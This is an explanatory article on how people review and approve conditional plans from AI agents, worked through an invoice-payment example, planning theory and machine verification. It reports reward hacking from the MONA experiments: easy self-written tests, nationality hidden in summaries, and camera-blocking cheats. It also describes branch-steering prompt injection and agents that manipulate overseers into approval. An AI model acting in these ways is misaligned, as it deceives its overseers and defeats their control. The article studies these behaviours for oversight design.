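# Human Oversight of AI Agents That Submit Conditional Plans

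## What a conditional plan is and what a reviewer approves

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, for example by opening web pages, editing files, sending messages or moving money. People often oversee such agents by reviewing what they intend to do and allowing or refusing it. Some agents ask for permission before every action, while others write a plan first and ask once. If that plan has branches, such as "if the price is under $500, buy; otherwise ask", the reviewer approves actions that may never happen, on conditions that nobody has checked yet. How much control this gives the reviewer depends on how agents write and run their plans, and on how well people can read them.

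### Sequences, conditional plans and policies

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that deals with computing courses of action, developed the vocabulary for describing plans well before language models. The simplest plan is a fixed action sequence, which lists actions in order without branches. In *Planning for Contingencies*, Pryor and Collins name the assumptions behind it: the planner knows the starting conditions in full, every action has a predictable outcome, and only the agent's own actions change the world. If any of these assumptions fails, the plan needs alternatives. One of their examples is a driver who plans to take one avenue and has a second in mind in case the first is blocked.

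A conditional plan states in advance which actions follow from which observations. A branch is the set of actions that the plan prescribes under a given condition. Its trigger is that condition together with the observation that shows whether it holds. A path is one run through the plan from its start to one of its ends. *AgentArmor* (2025), a paper on defending agents against malicious instructions, gives a typical example in which a user tells an agent to reschedule a pickup if a flight is more than two hours late and to confirm the pickup otherwise. The agent looks up the flight, finds a three-hour delay and reschedules. The trigger includes both the lookup and the two-hour threshold, and either could be wrong.

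A policy goes further and assigns an action to every situation the agent may meet. In *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, Meuleau and Smith (2012) connect these types of plan by counting the branch points, k. At k = 0, the plan is a fixed action sequence. With no limit on k, finding the best plan amounts to finding the best policy. The two NASA researchers wanted plans with few branches for a Mars rover's daily work, partly because scientists and operations staff had to be able to understand and change the plan.

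Conditional plans are often drawn as trees. In *Hybrid Conditional Planning using Answer Set Programming* (2017), an action node has at most one line leaving it, while a sensing node, where the agent finds something out, has at least two, each labeled with a possible result. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) gives a strict test of correctness for such trees. If actions and observations are deterministic, each possible initial state s determines a single path through the tree τ. The tree solves the problem only if τ(s) ⊨ G for every such s, which means that every path must end with the goal G achieved. One bad path makes the plan incorrect, however unlikely the state that leads to it. *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (2013) instead assigns a plan an expected utility, a weighted average of its value across the possible worlds. A plan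 with a rare disastrous path fails the strict test but can still have a high expected utility, so two careful reviewers with different standards could disagree about the same plan.

A plan written as a tree repeats any steps its branches share. In an example from the *Framework* paper, the agent does *a*, checks whether *c* is true, does *b* in one case and *d* followed by *e* in the other, and finishes with *g* either way. A tree needs two copies of *g*, while a graph whose branches rejoin needs only one. But even a short graph can contain many paths, and graphs can also contain loops. Meuleau and Smith used only trees, partly because NASA required rover plans without loops. The rover's resources only run down, so it never returns to an earlier state.

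### One invoice, three arrangements

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice. The company's purchase order, its record of what it agreed to pay, is for $10,000. The agent submits this conditional plan:

- If the amount matches the purchase order, pay.
- If the amount is up to 5% higher, pay and notify.
- If the supplier's page shows that its bank details have changed, update them and pay.
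- Otherwise, ask.

Under step-by-step approval, there would be no such document. The reviewer decides on each action just before it runs, usually for a reactive agent, which chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. Each request shows the actual amount and account number, but not what the agent will do later. The reviewer would have to decide whether to allow the update to the supplier's bank details without seeing the later payment that makes it dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally required approval by default for every file write and shell command.

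In plan-level approval, the reviewer makes one decision about the whole plan before execution. For example, the reviewer might approve a fixed action sequence such as "open the invoice, pay $10,000 to the account on file, file the receipt". The reviewer knows exactly which actions will run and in what order, but no one yet knows what the invoice contains.

With the conditional plan the reviewer sees every action the agent might take, plus the rules for choosing among them, but not which branch will run. Some of the values are missing too. The bank-details line has, in effect, a blank where the new account number goes, and the supplier's page will fill it after the approval. The arrangements come apart once the agent opens the invoice:

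| What the agent finds | Step-by-step approval | Fixed action sequence | Conditional plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice for $10,000 | Reviewer decides on a $10,000 payment | Pays $10,000 | Pays $10,000 |
| Invoice for $10,300 | Reviewer decides on a $10,300 payment | Pays $10,000, leaving $300 owing | Pays $10,300 and notifies |
| Invoice for $9,800 | Reviewer decides on a $9,800 payment | Pays $200 too much | Asks |
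| Invoice for $10,000, new bank details on the supplier's page | Reviewer decides on the update, then on the payment | Pays the old account | Pays the old or the new account, depending on which trigger it tests first |

Current products let users approve whole plans without requiring either form of plan. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user can review, edit and approve the whole plan before anything happens, and can still step in during execution. xAI's tool shows a similar preview, even in its automatic approval modes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent in which a planner with read-only tools writes a file for the user to approve. The file has seven sections, including implementation steps and risks, but none for conditions, so any branches have to go in the steps.

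AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, has a "human present" mode, in which the user approves the exact purchase, and a "human not present" mode, in which the user approves constraints on it. In the second mode, the agent puts together any purchase that fits the constraints, and the merchant and payment companies check it against them with ordinary deterministic code. For the invoice, the user might approve any payment of up to $10,500 to this supplier. This specifies less than a conditional plan does, because the agent chooses what to do within the limits.

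### When reality fits no branch

The invoice plan ends in "otherwise, ask", so it formally covers everything. Many plans have no such line, and even this one does not cover a payment system that crashes halfway through. When a plan does not cover a situation, the agent can stop, ask or replan.

When the agent meets a case its plan didn't foresee, stopping suits payments, which Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes as irreversible. The report recommends automated monitors that halt the agent or bring in a person when something looks wrong. A halt can still leave a task half done, for instance with new bank details on file and the bill unpaid. If the agent asks a person instead, that case goes back to step-by-step approval and its delays.

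Replanning is harder to reconcile with the original approval. Once the user has approved a plan in OpenDev, the agent works with full access to all tools, and if a failed test or other surprise disrupts the plan, it can call the planner again for a revised one. The user approved only the old plan, so unless the new one comes back for review, nobody has approved what the agent is now doing. *RunAgent* (2026), a system that executes plain-language plans containing keywords such as IF and GOTO, handles failure differently. When a step fails more than a set number of times, the system substitutes a language model's response so that the run can finish. That may be harmless when the step is to summarize a document, but if the step is a payment, the reviewer has in effect approved whatever the model improvises.

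### Why agents submit conditional plans

Conditional plans are appealing partly because they interrupt the reviewer less often. The invoice plan needs an answer from the reviewer in only one of its four cases. Anthropic observes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add that prompts can be too technical or arrive after the decision that mattered, and that confirming every action can cancel the benefit of delegating.

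A conditional plan also lets the reviewer leave while the agent works. Under Claude Code's older default, a developer could not start a large task and walk away. A fixed action sequence permits that, but goes wrong the first time something unexpected happens, whereas a conditional plan can continue through any events its author foresaw. The drawback is that time passes between approval and action. Zhu and Cai warn that an agent with lasting permissions may encounter changed policies or assumptions that no longer hold. To limit this risk, AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish. It also forbids the agent from presenting another set of open permissions unless it has received a rejection for the previous one, which prevents several purchases on one approval.

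A third reason is security. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or an email, which is known as prompt injection, and a reactive agent reads such text before it chooses its next action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) therefore have a planner write the complete branching plan before the agent looks at anything untrusted. A separate perception model reads the screen later and cannot change the plan. The agent executes only actions that the plan contains, a property called control-flow integrity. They built this for security rather than for human review, but because the plan is complete before execution, a person can also read it in full.

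The guarantee does not provide data-flow integrity, which would prevent untrusted content from choosing the branch or setting the critical values of an action. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the approach to systems of several agents, also finds that untrusted data cannot add new paths but can steer the agent among the existing ones. This limit matters for the invoice because the approved plan already has a branch that replaces the bank details and pays, so an attacker who can alter the supplier's page does not need a new path.

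### The reviewer's five questions

Someone who approves the conditional plan is judging whether the actions are right, whether the triggers are right, whether the agent will correctly recognize at run time when a trigger has been met, whether any case is missing, and whether the agent will keep to the plan. Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others.

Judging the actions is the most familiar part, since reviewers do it for a fixed action sequence too. In a conditional plan, they have to judge each action in the circumstances in which its branch would run. Paying a supplier is routine, but many companies would require a phone call first if the supplier's bank details had changed minutes earlier. The invoice plan doesn't include that call.

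A reviewer needs to check the triggers separately, and in this plan they are faulty. They overlap, and the plan does not specify what the agent should do when two of them hold at once. If the agent tests them in order and acts on the first that holds, it would pay an invoice for exactly $10,000 to the old account even if the supplier really has moved banks. It would reach the bank-details branch only when the amount has failed both earlier tests, so it would pay a $40,000 invoice in full to a new account. Testing the supplier's page first would not prevent this, because the bank-details branch does not check the amount. The author of the plan may have meant that branch as an addition to the two amount rules, but a reviewer who reads it that way approves a different plan from the one the agent will run.

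Even when a trigger is well written, the agent can misjudge whether it has been met. *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) defines a conditional plan as a graph of actions and outcomes. A separate function, the "determiner", decides at run time which outcome has occurred, and the definition treats it as a black box outside the plan. Pryor and Collins likewise separate the steps that gather information from the steps that decide on a branch. In Foerster and colleagues' system, the perception model first describes the screen, then another model call compares the description with the predicted condition and returns true or false. Either step can introduce a mistake. The agent can check an invoice amount by arithmetic once it has read the number correctly, but it needs judgment to decide whether a notice about new bank details is genuine. The reviewer sees only the wording of the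 trigger and cannot know how the agent will make that judgment.

Missing cases are hard to spot because the plan doesn't mention them. Pryor and Collins hold that a planner must be able to list the contingencies before it can construct a valid plan, and their own program, Cassandra, assumes that it knows every source of uncertainty and every possible outcome. Nobody has a complete list of what can happen with invoices. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* notes that plans covering all possible observations can become too large to be practical, so people writing plans will often leave cases out on purpose. The "otherwise, ask" line makes the agent ask about an invoice that fits no trigger, but not about one that fits the wrong trigger. If the supplier sends the same $10,000 invoice twice, the amount matches both times and the agent pays twice.

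Researchers have made some direct measurements on the last question, whether the agent will keep to the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans for tasks in web browsing, software engineering and a simulated household. They gave each plan to a standard reactive agent as guidance, without enforcing it, and then used a rule-based checker to test whether the declared steps had occurred in the declared order. Depending on the model, between 12% and 45% of runs passed on three of the four benchmarks, and between 42% and 68% on the fourth, WebArena. Runs with longer plans passed much less often. For DeepSeek-V4 on the web benchmark Mind2Web, the pass rate fell from 73% for the shortest plans to 6% for plans of more than ten steps.

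These figures only partly apply to conditional plans, because the checker scored the order of steps and not the choice of branches. The models tested were also smaller, open-weight ones, so the strongest commercial agents may do better. The test allowed extra actions between the declared steps, so a run with an additional, unapproved payment in the middle could have passed. When Oota and colleagues ran the tasks with software that enforced the planning pattern the model had chosen, success on the household benchmark rose from 48% to 92%. However, one of those patterns rewrites the remaining steps after each observation. The relevant pattern for a reviewer who has approved particular actions is the one that follows a complete plan without replanning.

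## How many cases a branching plan contains

The invoice plan has four branches, and a reviewer can think each one through in a few minutes. For longer plans, the number of lines is a poor guide to how much there is to review, because two plans of the same length can contain very different numbers of paths, depending on whether their branches rejoin.

### Counting paths

A plan with forty yes/no checks has 41 paths if any failed check ends the plan, as in a checklist for accepting a new supplier where every failure means "stop and ask". The agent can fail at any one of the forty checks or pass them all.

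Now suppose that each check chooses between two actions, and the agent goes on to the next check either way. One such line might be "if the supplier is abroad, add the transfer fee; otherwise add nothing". Each check doubles the number of paths, so 40 checks produce 2⁴⁰ paths, or about 1.1 trillion.

At ten seconds for each outcome of each check, reading every line of either plan once takes less than fifteen minutes. Going through every path at one per second would take 41 seconds for the first plan and about 35,000 years for the second.

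Line-by-line reading is enough if each action is right or wrong regardless of what came before. It fails when two lines that are harmless separately do damage together. For example, an early branch might update a supplier's bank details, and a much later one might raise the payment limit for suppliers with a long record. Together they can send a large sum to an account that nobody has checked. A reviewer who reaches check 30 in the checklist knows that the agent has passed the previous 29, but in the plan that rejoins, the agent may have arrived there by any of 2²⁹ histories, more than 500 million.

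A reviewer could look only at combinations of two checks. Forty checks form 780 pairs with four outcomes each, which makes 3,120 cases, or nearly nine hours at ten seconds per case. Combinations of three come to 79,040 cases and about 220 hours. A careful person could review every pair for an important plan, but hardly anyone would review every combination of three.

The raw count can also exaggerate the problem, because many paths may be impossible. If all forty checks compare the same invoice amount with forty different thresholds, the thresholds divide the possible amounts into only 41 ranges, so at most 41 of the 1.1 trillion paths can occur. Other paths are possible but very unlikely. If each check independently comes out the usual way 99% of the time, over 99% of runs follow one of the 821 paths with no more than two unusual results. A reviewer who studied only those paths would miss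 few of the runs that occur by chance, but an attacker could deliberately trigger one of the others.

### What complexity theory says about conditional plans

Researchers in planning have studied a related question, which is how hard it is to determine whether a plan that always reaches its goal exists at all. They measure difficulty by how the necessary time or memory grows with the length of the problem's description. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, completed the main results for planning without probabilities. They depend on how much the agent can observe, and on whether each action has one predictable result or several possible ones:

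| What the agent can observe | One result per action | Several possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Some things | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the problem's description. EXP allows exponential time, EXPSPACE exponential memory, and 2-EXP doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Each planning problem in the table belongs to its listed class and is as hard as any problem in it. Other researchers had already established the EXP result and, for agents that observe nothing, the EXPSPACE result. Rintanen gave new proofs of how hard those two problems are and was the first to prove the 2-EXP result.

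The increase comes from hidden information and from branching, where an action can have more than one result. An agent that cannot see everything has to track the set of states it might be in. Five yes/no facts about the world give 32 states, but about 4.3 billion sets of states. With branching, the planner needs only one good action at each choice, but the plan must then succeed for every possible result of that action. An agent paying invoices can read a supplier's page but can't see whether a notice on it is genuine, and its actions can fail in several ways. Its task therefore belongs in the hardest cell of the table.

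These results apply only indirectly to a reviewer's work. They concern whether a plan exists, while the reviewer already has one and wants to know whether it is sound. They also describe the hardest problems in each class, and an ordinary office task may have a short plan that is easy to find. But they do rule out a fast general method for deciding whether some plan would handle every case, so a reviewer can't assume that the agent looked for a complete plan and found it, or that a complete plan existed.

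Checking a given plan can also involve many cases. Rintanen defines a correct plan through a graph whose nodes each pair a state of the world with a position in the plan. With forty yes/no facts and ten positions, that graph has about 11 trillion nodes, although programs that verify plans can often avoid listing them one by one. But he also proves that if every action has one predictable result, a plan can have no more usable paths than there are starting states. A company that could receive only 200 different invoices would then use at most 200 paths, even in the plan with 1.1 trillion.

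### The dispute over plans for every situation

A reviewer might want a plan that covers every situation, so that the agent never has to improvise. Planning researchers argued in the late 1980s about whether such plans were practical. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed that a program could write them. A "universal plan" is built from a goal, without a fixed starting point, and specifies a reaction for each anticipated situation. The environment's behavior determines which part of the plan the robot executes. Schoppers described one universal plan as a compact representation of every ordinary plan for reaching the goal.

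*Universal Planning* (Ginsberg, 1989) uses a counting argument to show that most universal plans, which it defines as complete policies, need large electronic circuits to store them. A robot with *n* independent yes/no sensors can meet 2ⁿ situations. If it can freely combine *a* possible actions, there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) different universal plans. There are at most 16ᵍ(g + n)^(2g + a) circuits with *g* logic gates, which is far fewer than the number of plans when *g* is small. The number of gates needed for most plans therefore grows roughly as 2ⁿ. For a single decision, whether to act or not, the formula gives a minimum of about 60 gates for a typical plan with ten sensors and about 31,000 with twenty.

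He did not think that approximation would help much, since even deciding whether to act requires a circuit of exponential size. One of his examples is a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", starting from any of more than 362,880 arrangements. Another is a person stacking blocks while a baby keeps moving them. After a few failures, the person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the sensible choice could depend on whose baby it is.

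Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the argument applies only to arbitrary functions. The same reasoning would show that business data processing is impossible, because computing an arbitrary function of that many records would need exponential work. Real tasks have structure, and a system can also remember where it is in a task instead of reacting only to its current sensor readings. Chapman built Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks. Its central circuit has only 152 gates, yet Blockhead acted correctly in all of the roughly 10⁵⁶ arrangements of 45 blocks. It keeps track of a few marked positions and ignores everything else. For example, if a block it needs has others on top of it, Blockhead moves them to the table without considering which blocks they are.

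The 152 gates do not include Blockhead's visual system, which can find a block with a given letter on request. Ginsberg had already criticized another solution to the fruitcake problem for relying on sensors built for it, such as one that reported which block to move first. Chapman argued that his visual operations were general-purpose, apart from the ability to read letters. An agent can similarly shorten the plan it submits for review by putting many cases inside one condition. "If the change of bank details is genuine, update them" is a single line, but it covers every kind of forgery and every honest reason for changing banks, and the reviewer has not examined those cases.

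Schoppers defended universal plans on different grounds in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), describing them as stored reactions to classes of situations, which take up space but save time when the agent has to respond. He opposed both storing everything and working everything out on the spot, but argued for storing more. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg found some common ground in the distinction between plans that specify actions for all situations and plans that cover only some, mainly to store the results of earlier planning.

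Ginsberg's original article allowed for the second type. He explicitly declined to argue that planning for all reasonably likely, or even all "vaguely likely", contingencies was impractical. An agent with such a plan must either replan when something unexpected happens or accept the limits of what its designers foresaw. The invoice plan, with its final "otherwise, ask", fits this description. Together, the two sides give a reviewer good reason to distrust any agent that says its plan covers everything, but no reason to reject a plan for having branches. How large agents' plans are in practice has to be measured.

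### Which branches deserve attention

If no plan can cover everything, someone has to choose which cases it should include. Onder and Pollack (1997), in *Contingency Selection in Plan Generation*, treat that choice as a key question in conditional planning. A reviewer with limited time has a similar choice to make about which branches to read closely. A simple expected-loss formula helps:

R = Σ pᵢ × fᵢ × mᵢ × Cᵢ

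For each branch, p is the chance that it runs, f is the chance that it has a flaw, m is the chance that the reviewer misses the flaw, and C is the loss if the flawed branch runs. The expected loss from one run of the plan is the sum of p × f × m × C over all branches.

Suppose the plan has a 0.1% chance of running the branch that updates the supplier's bank details and pays, and a flaw in that branch would lose $100,000. The loss can exceed the $10,000 purchase order because this branch does not check the amount. If the flaw is certain to exist and the reviewer is certain to miss it, the branch adds 0.001 × $100,000 = $100 to the expected loss each time the plan runs. A reviewer who catches the flaw nine times out of ten reduces that to $10.

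The routine branch, which pays when the amount matches, can contribute just as much. Suppose it runs 90% of the time and has a flaw that loses an average of $150 per run, perhaps because it sometimes pays the same invoice twice. On the same assumptions about flaws and review, it contributes $135. When nobody is trying to cause harm, the reviewer should therefore check frequent branches as well as those with large possible losses, and rank them all by probability times loss. A branch that runs once in a million times and could lose $100,000 contributes at most ten cents.

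An adversary changes the first term. If an attacker can make the bank-details trigger true at will, p rises from 0.001 to 1 in the runs they attack, and the expected loss rises from $100 to $100,000. Even if they attack only one run in a hundred, the average over all runs is about $1,100, far more than the routine branch's $135. Experiments on branch steering, in which an attacker falsifies a harmful branch's trigger so that the branch runs, show how this works in practice.

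In this situation the reviewer should ask whether an outsider can influence the branch's trigger and how much money the branch could lose, rather than how often it normally runs. Careful reading also becomes a weaker defense, because a reviewer who catches nine flaws in ten still leaves an expected loss of $10,000 per attacked run. Removing the branch, or requiring a phone call before the payment, would be a stronger defense.

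The formula treats each branch separately, so it misses losses that arise only when two branches run in the same execution. An exact sum would need one term for every path. Under ordinary conditions, summing over the 821 likely paths might approximate it well, but an attacker who controls several triggers can pick the worst path in the plan, including one that would almost never occur by chance.

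### One decision or many

With step-by-step approval, the reviewer doesn't have to consider every path. Each run of the plan with 1.1 trillion paths passes through only forty checks, so the reviewer makes about forty decisions, all based on facts the agent has actually found. The reviewer must repeat this work for every run, so a thousand runs would need 40,000 decisions. Plan-level approval needs only one review, at the start, but the reviewer has to imagine what the agent will observe. In the invoice plan, the reviewer must judge a hypothetical notice about new bank details, while a step-by-step reviewer could look at the real notice and see that its web address is misspelled.

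In 2014, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a theoretical case for judging individual actions when he proposed "approval-directed agents". Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating, rather than choosing actions for their outcomes. Christiano sees it as an advantage that the overseer need not decide in advance what the agent should do in an unforeseen situation, since the agent will do what the overseer would approve of once the situation arises. A conditional plan, however, requires its author and reviewer to decide in advance.

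He also expected mistakes to be milder. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent should behave carelessly too, without working against the overseer. However, the overseer's judgment limits the agent's performance. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

One objection is that an agent searching for approval could find something that manipulates the overseer into giving it. The usual reply is that this risk depends on what the overseer rates. An agent that searches over whole sequences of actions, and gets one verdict on each sequence, may find one whose description misleads the overseer. An agent that searches over single actions has much less material to mislead with. This counts against approving whole plans, especially when the agent has had many chances to learn which plans people accept. Approving single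 actions is not necessarily safe either, because one misleading request may be enough.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method. They were concerned with reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where an agent that learns from rewards earns a high reward through behavior its designers would not want. They define a multi-step reward hack as one involving at least two steps that are jointly necessary for the high reward but insufficient individually. Updating the bank details and then paying has the same structure, which a reviewer who approves one step at a time can miss.

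Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its current reward plus the rewards it expects later. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes the later rewards and adds the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. At each state s the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are worth taking. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, within their model, an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It does still have an incentive to influence the approval it receives for the current action.

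The MONA paper reports experiments on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, which made the second step trivial. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on tests it had not written. In another task, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary. Unlike the model trained with MONA, the ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

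The third task was a small grid world in which an agent could block a camera and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalyzes data that the MONA team released. In that data, a neural network with ordinary training ended up cheating in 91.5% of cases. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could act on. The invoice plan therefore contains several steps, even though its reviewer approves it once. The researchers hypothesize that branching makes a series of steps harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length, and they advise designers to make each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. MONA does not protect against a hack within one step, so if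 training treated a whole conditional plan as one action to approve, MONA would not protect against hacks anywhere in the plan.

They also found that the hidden use of nationality came back when they based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model completed the loan task. They conclude that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on its results. Simulating a plan before approving it may still be sensible for a single decision, but it becomes dangerous if the agent then trains on those approvals, because the agent can learn to produce plans whose simulated results look good.

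There are serious objections to MONA. It may prevent an agent from learning excellent strategies that people would not recognize. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they thought could be detected by other means. They also acknowledge Richard Ngo's objection to short-sighted training in general, that a model may learn to plan ahead internally anyway. They claim only that MONA removes the incentive to plan ahead that reinforcement learning would provide.

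A perfect overseer is also unavailable outside a toy problem. When Heath replaced it with a trained classifier, the best version showed no cheating but did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Most of that drop probably reflects too little training, since his trial runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The runs were too short to show how well an imperfect overseer would do.

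These experiments study how agents learn, and none of them had a person review a plan. A company that approves invoices does not change what its agent has learned. The argument about step size applies more easily to plan review, because it depends on what an overseer can evaluate. Plan-level approval is better for catching a harmful strategy spread over several steps, if the plan has few enough paths to think through. Step-by-step approval is better when the decision depends on details that nobody can know beforehand.

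A reviewer can combine advance approval and questions in the same plan. In the invoice plan, the reviewer could approve the two amount rules in advance and change the bank-details branch to "ask". That branch has a 0.1% chance of running, so the change would add about one question per thousand invoices. When asked, the reviewer would see the actual notice, account number and amount, and would know from the plan that a payment was the next step.

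## Checking branching plans by machine

A program can often check 1.1 trillion paths, too many for a person to read, without examining them one by one. Plan verification means checking by machine that every path through a plan satisfies a stated property. One standard method, model checking, turns the plan into a graph of possible situations, called states, and searches it for a violation. If it finds one, it returns the path that leads there.

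### Searching the invoice plan

A state records everything relevant at one moment. For the invoice plan, it records four facts: the range the amount falls in (equal to the purchase order, up to 5% higher, more than 5% higher, or lower), whether the supplier's page shows new bank details, which account the company has on file, and which step the agent has reached. An arrow connects two states if one step of the plan leads from the first to the second. There are eight starting states, one for each combination of amount range and whether the page shows new details. If the agent tests the triggers in the order written, the whole graph has 38 states.

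Suppose the reviewer asks for the property "never pay an account that is not on file". The checker visits all 38 states and finds no violation. This is correct but useless, because the bank-details branch puts the new account on file just before paying it. The reviewer meant "never pay an account that was not on file when the plan started". In linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for rules about sequences of states, the corrected property is

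G (pay → account = original),

where G means "in this state and every later one". The plan breaks this rule in two of the eight starting situations:

| Invoice amount | Page shows no change | Page shows new bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the purchase order | Pays the original account | Pays the original account |
| Up to 5% higher | Pays the original account, notifies | Pays the original account, notifies |
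| More than 5% higher | Asks | Updates the file, pays the new account |
| Lower | Asks | Updates the file, pays the new account |

The checker returns one of these failures as a counterexample. With an amount filled in, it might start with a $40,000 invoice arriving while the page shows new bank details. The amount fails both amount tests, but the bank-details trigger holds, so the agent replaces the account on file. It then pays $40,000 to the new account.

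The reviewer can judge this counterexample in under a minute, without having to imagine what might go wrong or remember the other branches. This helps more with longer plans. In a plan with forty checks, a counterexample passes through at most forty, and it would show the early change of bank details and the much later rise in the payment limit together in one short sequence. But each counterexample reveals only one fault, so the reviewer has to run the checker again after each repair.

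The result also depends on how the plan is modeled. If the modeler leaves the order of the triggers open, as the plan does, the checker finds another failure, for an ordinary $10,000 invoice. No search of this graph will reveal that the plan pays duplicate invoices, because the model contains only one invoice.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

A reviewer also wants to know whether the plan will get the job done, which is harder to define when actions can fail. Suppose the payment system sometimes times out. In *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), Cimatti, Pistore, Roveri and Traverso treat three kinds of guarantee, which, according to *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), researchers had introduced in 1997 and 1998:

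- A weak plan reaches its goal on at least one possible path. "Pay the invoice" is a weak plan for getting the supplier paid, since it works if the system responds.
- A strong plan reaches its goal on every possible path. "Pay; if the system times out, hand the invoice to a person" is a strong plan for the goal "paid or handed over".
- A strong cyclic plan may repeat steps, but a path to the goal remains open from every state it can lead to. "Pay; if the system times out, try again" is strong cyclic.

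*The Planning Spectrum* (2011) describes strong cyclic planning as a compromise between the other two, suited to trial and error, such as trying to pick up an object until it works. The algorithms in *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) build plans backward from the goal. For a strong plan, they add only states where some action is certain to lead into the set already covered, and they fail if they run out of such states before reaching the start. For a strong cyclic plan, they can also add states where an action might lead there. The resulting plan guarantees progress only in its strong parts, and the agent can loop in the others.

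*A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) treats strong cyclic planning as equivalent to finding a plan that reaches its goal with probability 1. If an agent keeps retrying a payment and each attempt independently succeeds 90% of the time, the first three attempts all time out in one run in a thousand, and the chance that it fails forever is zero. But if the supplier has closed the account, every attempt fails and the agent retries forever. A reviewer who approves a retry loop is therefore assuming something about why attempts fail. The loop could also pay twice if a payment that timed out had gone through.

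All three guarantees concern reaching a goal, but a strong plan can reach it in a harmful way. A plan that pays every invoice to whatever account the supplier's page shows is strong for the goal "invoice paid". *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026), a guide to the limits of one verification language, describes the two basic kinds of rule as "always" and "eventually". The invoice reviewer needs one rule of each kind, that payments always go to the original account and that the agent eventually pays or asks.

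### Why the graph is the hard part

Once the graph exists, checking it takes little computation, because a standard search visits each state and each arrow only once. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) apply this search to agents whose developers have laid out their behavior as a graph of steps. Their program extracts the graph from four common agent frameworks. To test whether a person must approve before a sensitive action, it removes all the human-approval steps and searches again from the start. If the search still reaches the action, some path avoids approval.

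In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. The checker finds the dead end without running the agent and prints the path that leads there. It can also enforce rules about order, such as "phone the supplier before paying", by tracking whether the call has happened by each point in the search.

The program checked graphs of up to 5,000 steps in under a second. Of 18 workflows that Xavier and colleagues built for testing, 27% had structural defects such as dead ends, and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval. They deliberately included faults in the test set, so these figures do not measure how common such faults are in real agents.

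The checker is fast because these graphs leave out most of the data. The plan with forty checks whose branches rejoin has 1.1 trillion paths, but its graph has only about 120 nodes (forty checks with two actions each). The search marks each node once, however many paths pass through it. Because of the missing data, the checker can also report impossible paths, such as one where the same invoice is both above and below $10,000.

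To rule those out, the graph must record the facts as well as the steps, and each additional yes/no fact can double its size. Model checkers can avoid listing every node by describing large sets of states with a single formula. They can also limit the search to paths up to a fixed length, but then they miss violations that occur only on longer paths.

These methods help, but existing verified systems handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies. None of the studies applied model checking to realistic long tasks, which can involve hundreds of actions. The review defines a plan as a sequence without branches, so the limit for conditional plans may be lower.

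### From plain language to a formal model

Language models usually write plans in ordinary language, so the plan and the rules have to be translated before a checker can use them. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) involves the user in this step. GPT-4 writes a plan for something like a dinner party or a week of appointments. It also extracts the rules from the user's request, fits them into templates for six kinds of timing rule, and translates them into LTL and then into the language of the PRISM model checker.

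The system translates each rule back into English, and the user either approves it or asks for another attempt. The user sets how strict each rule is with a slider. The checker, PRISM, is less likely to test a less strict rule, and a plan that breaks one still counts as valid, although the user gets a notice. PRISM lists any broken rules and GPT-4 revises the plan, for up to three rounds in total.

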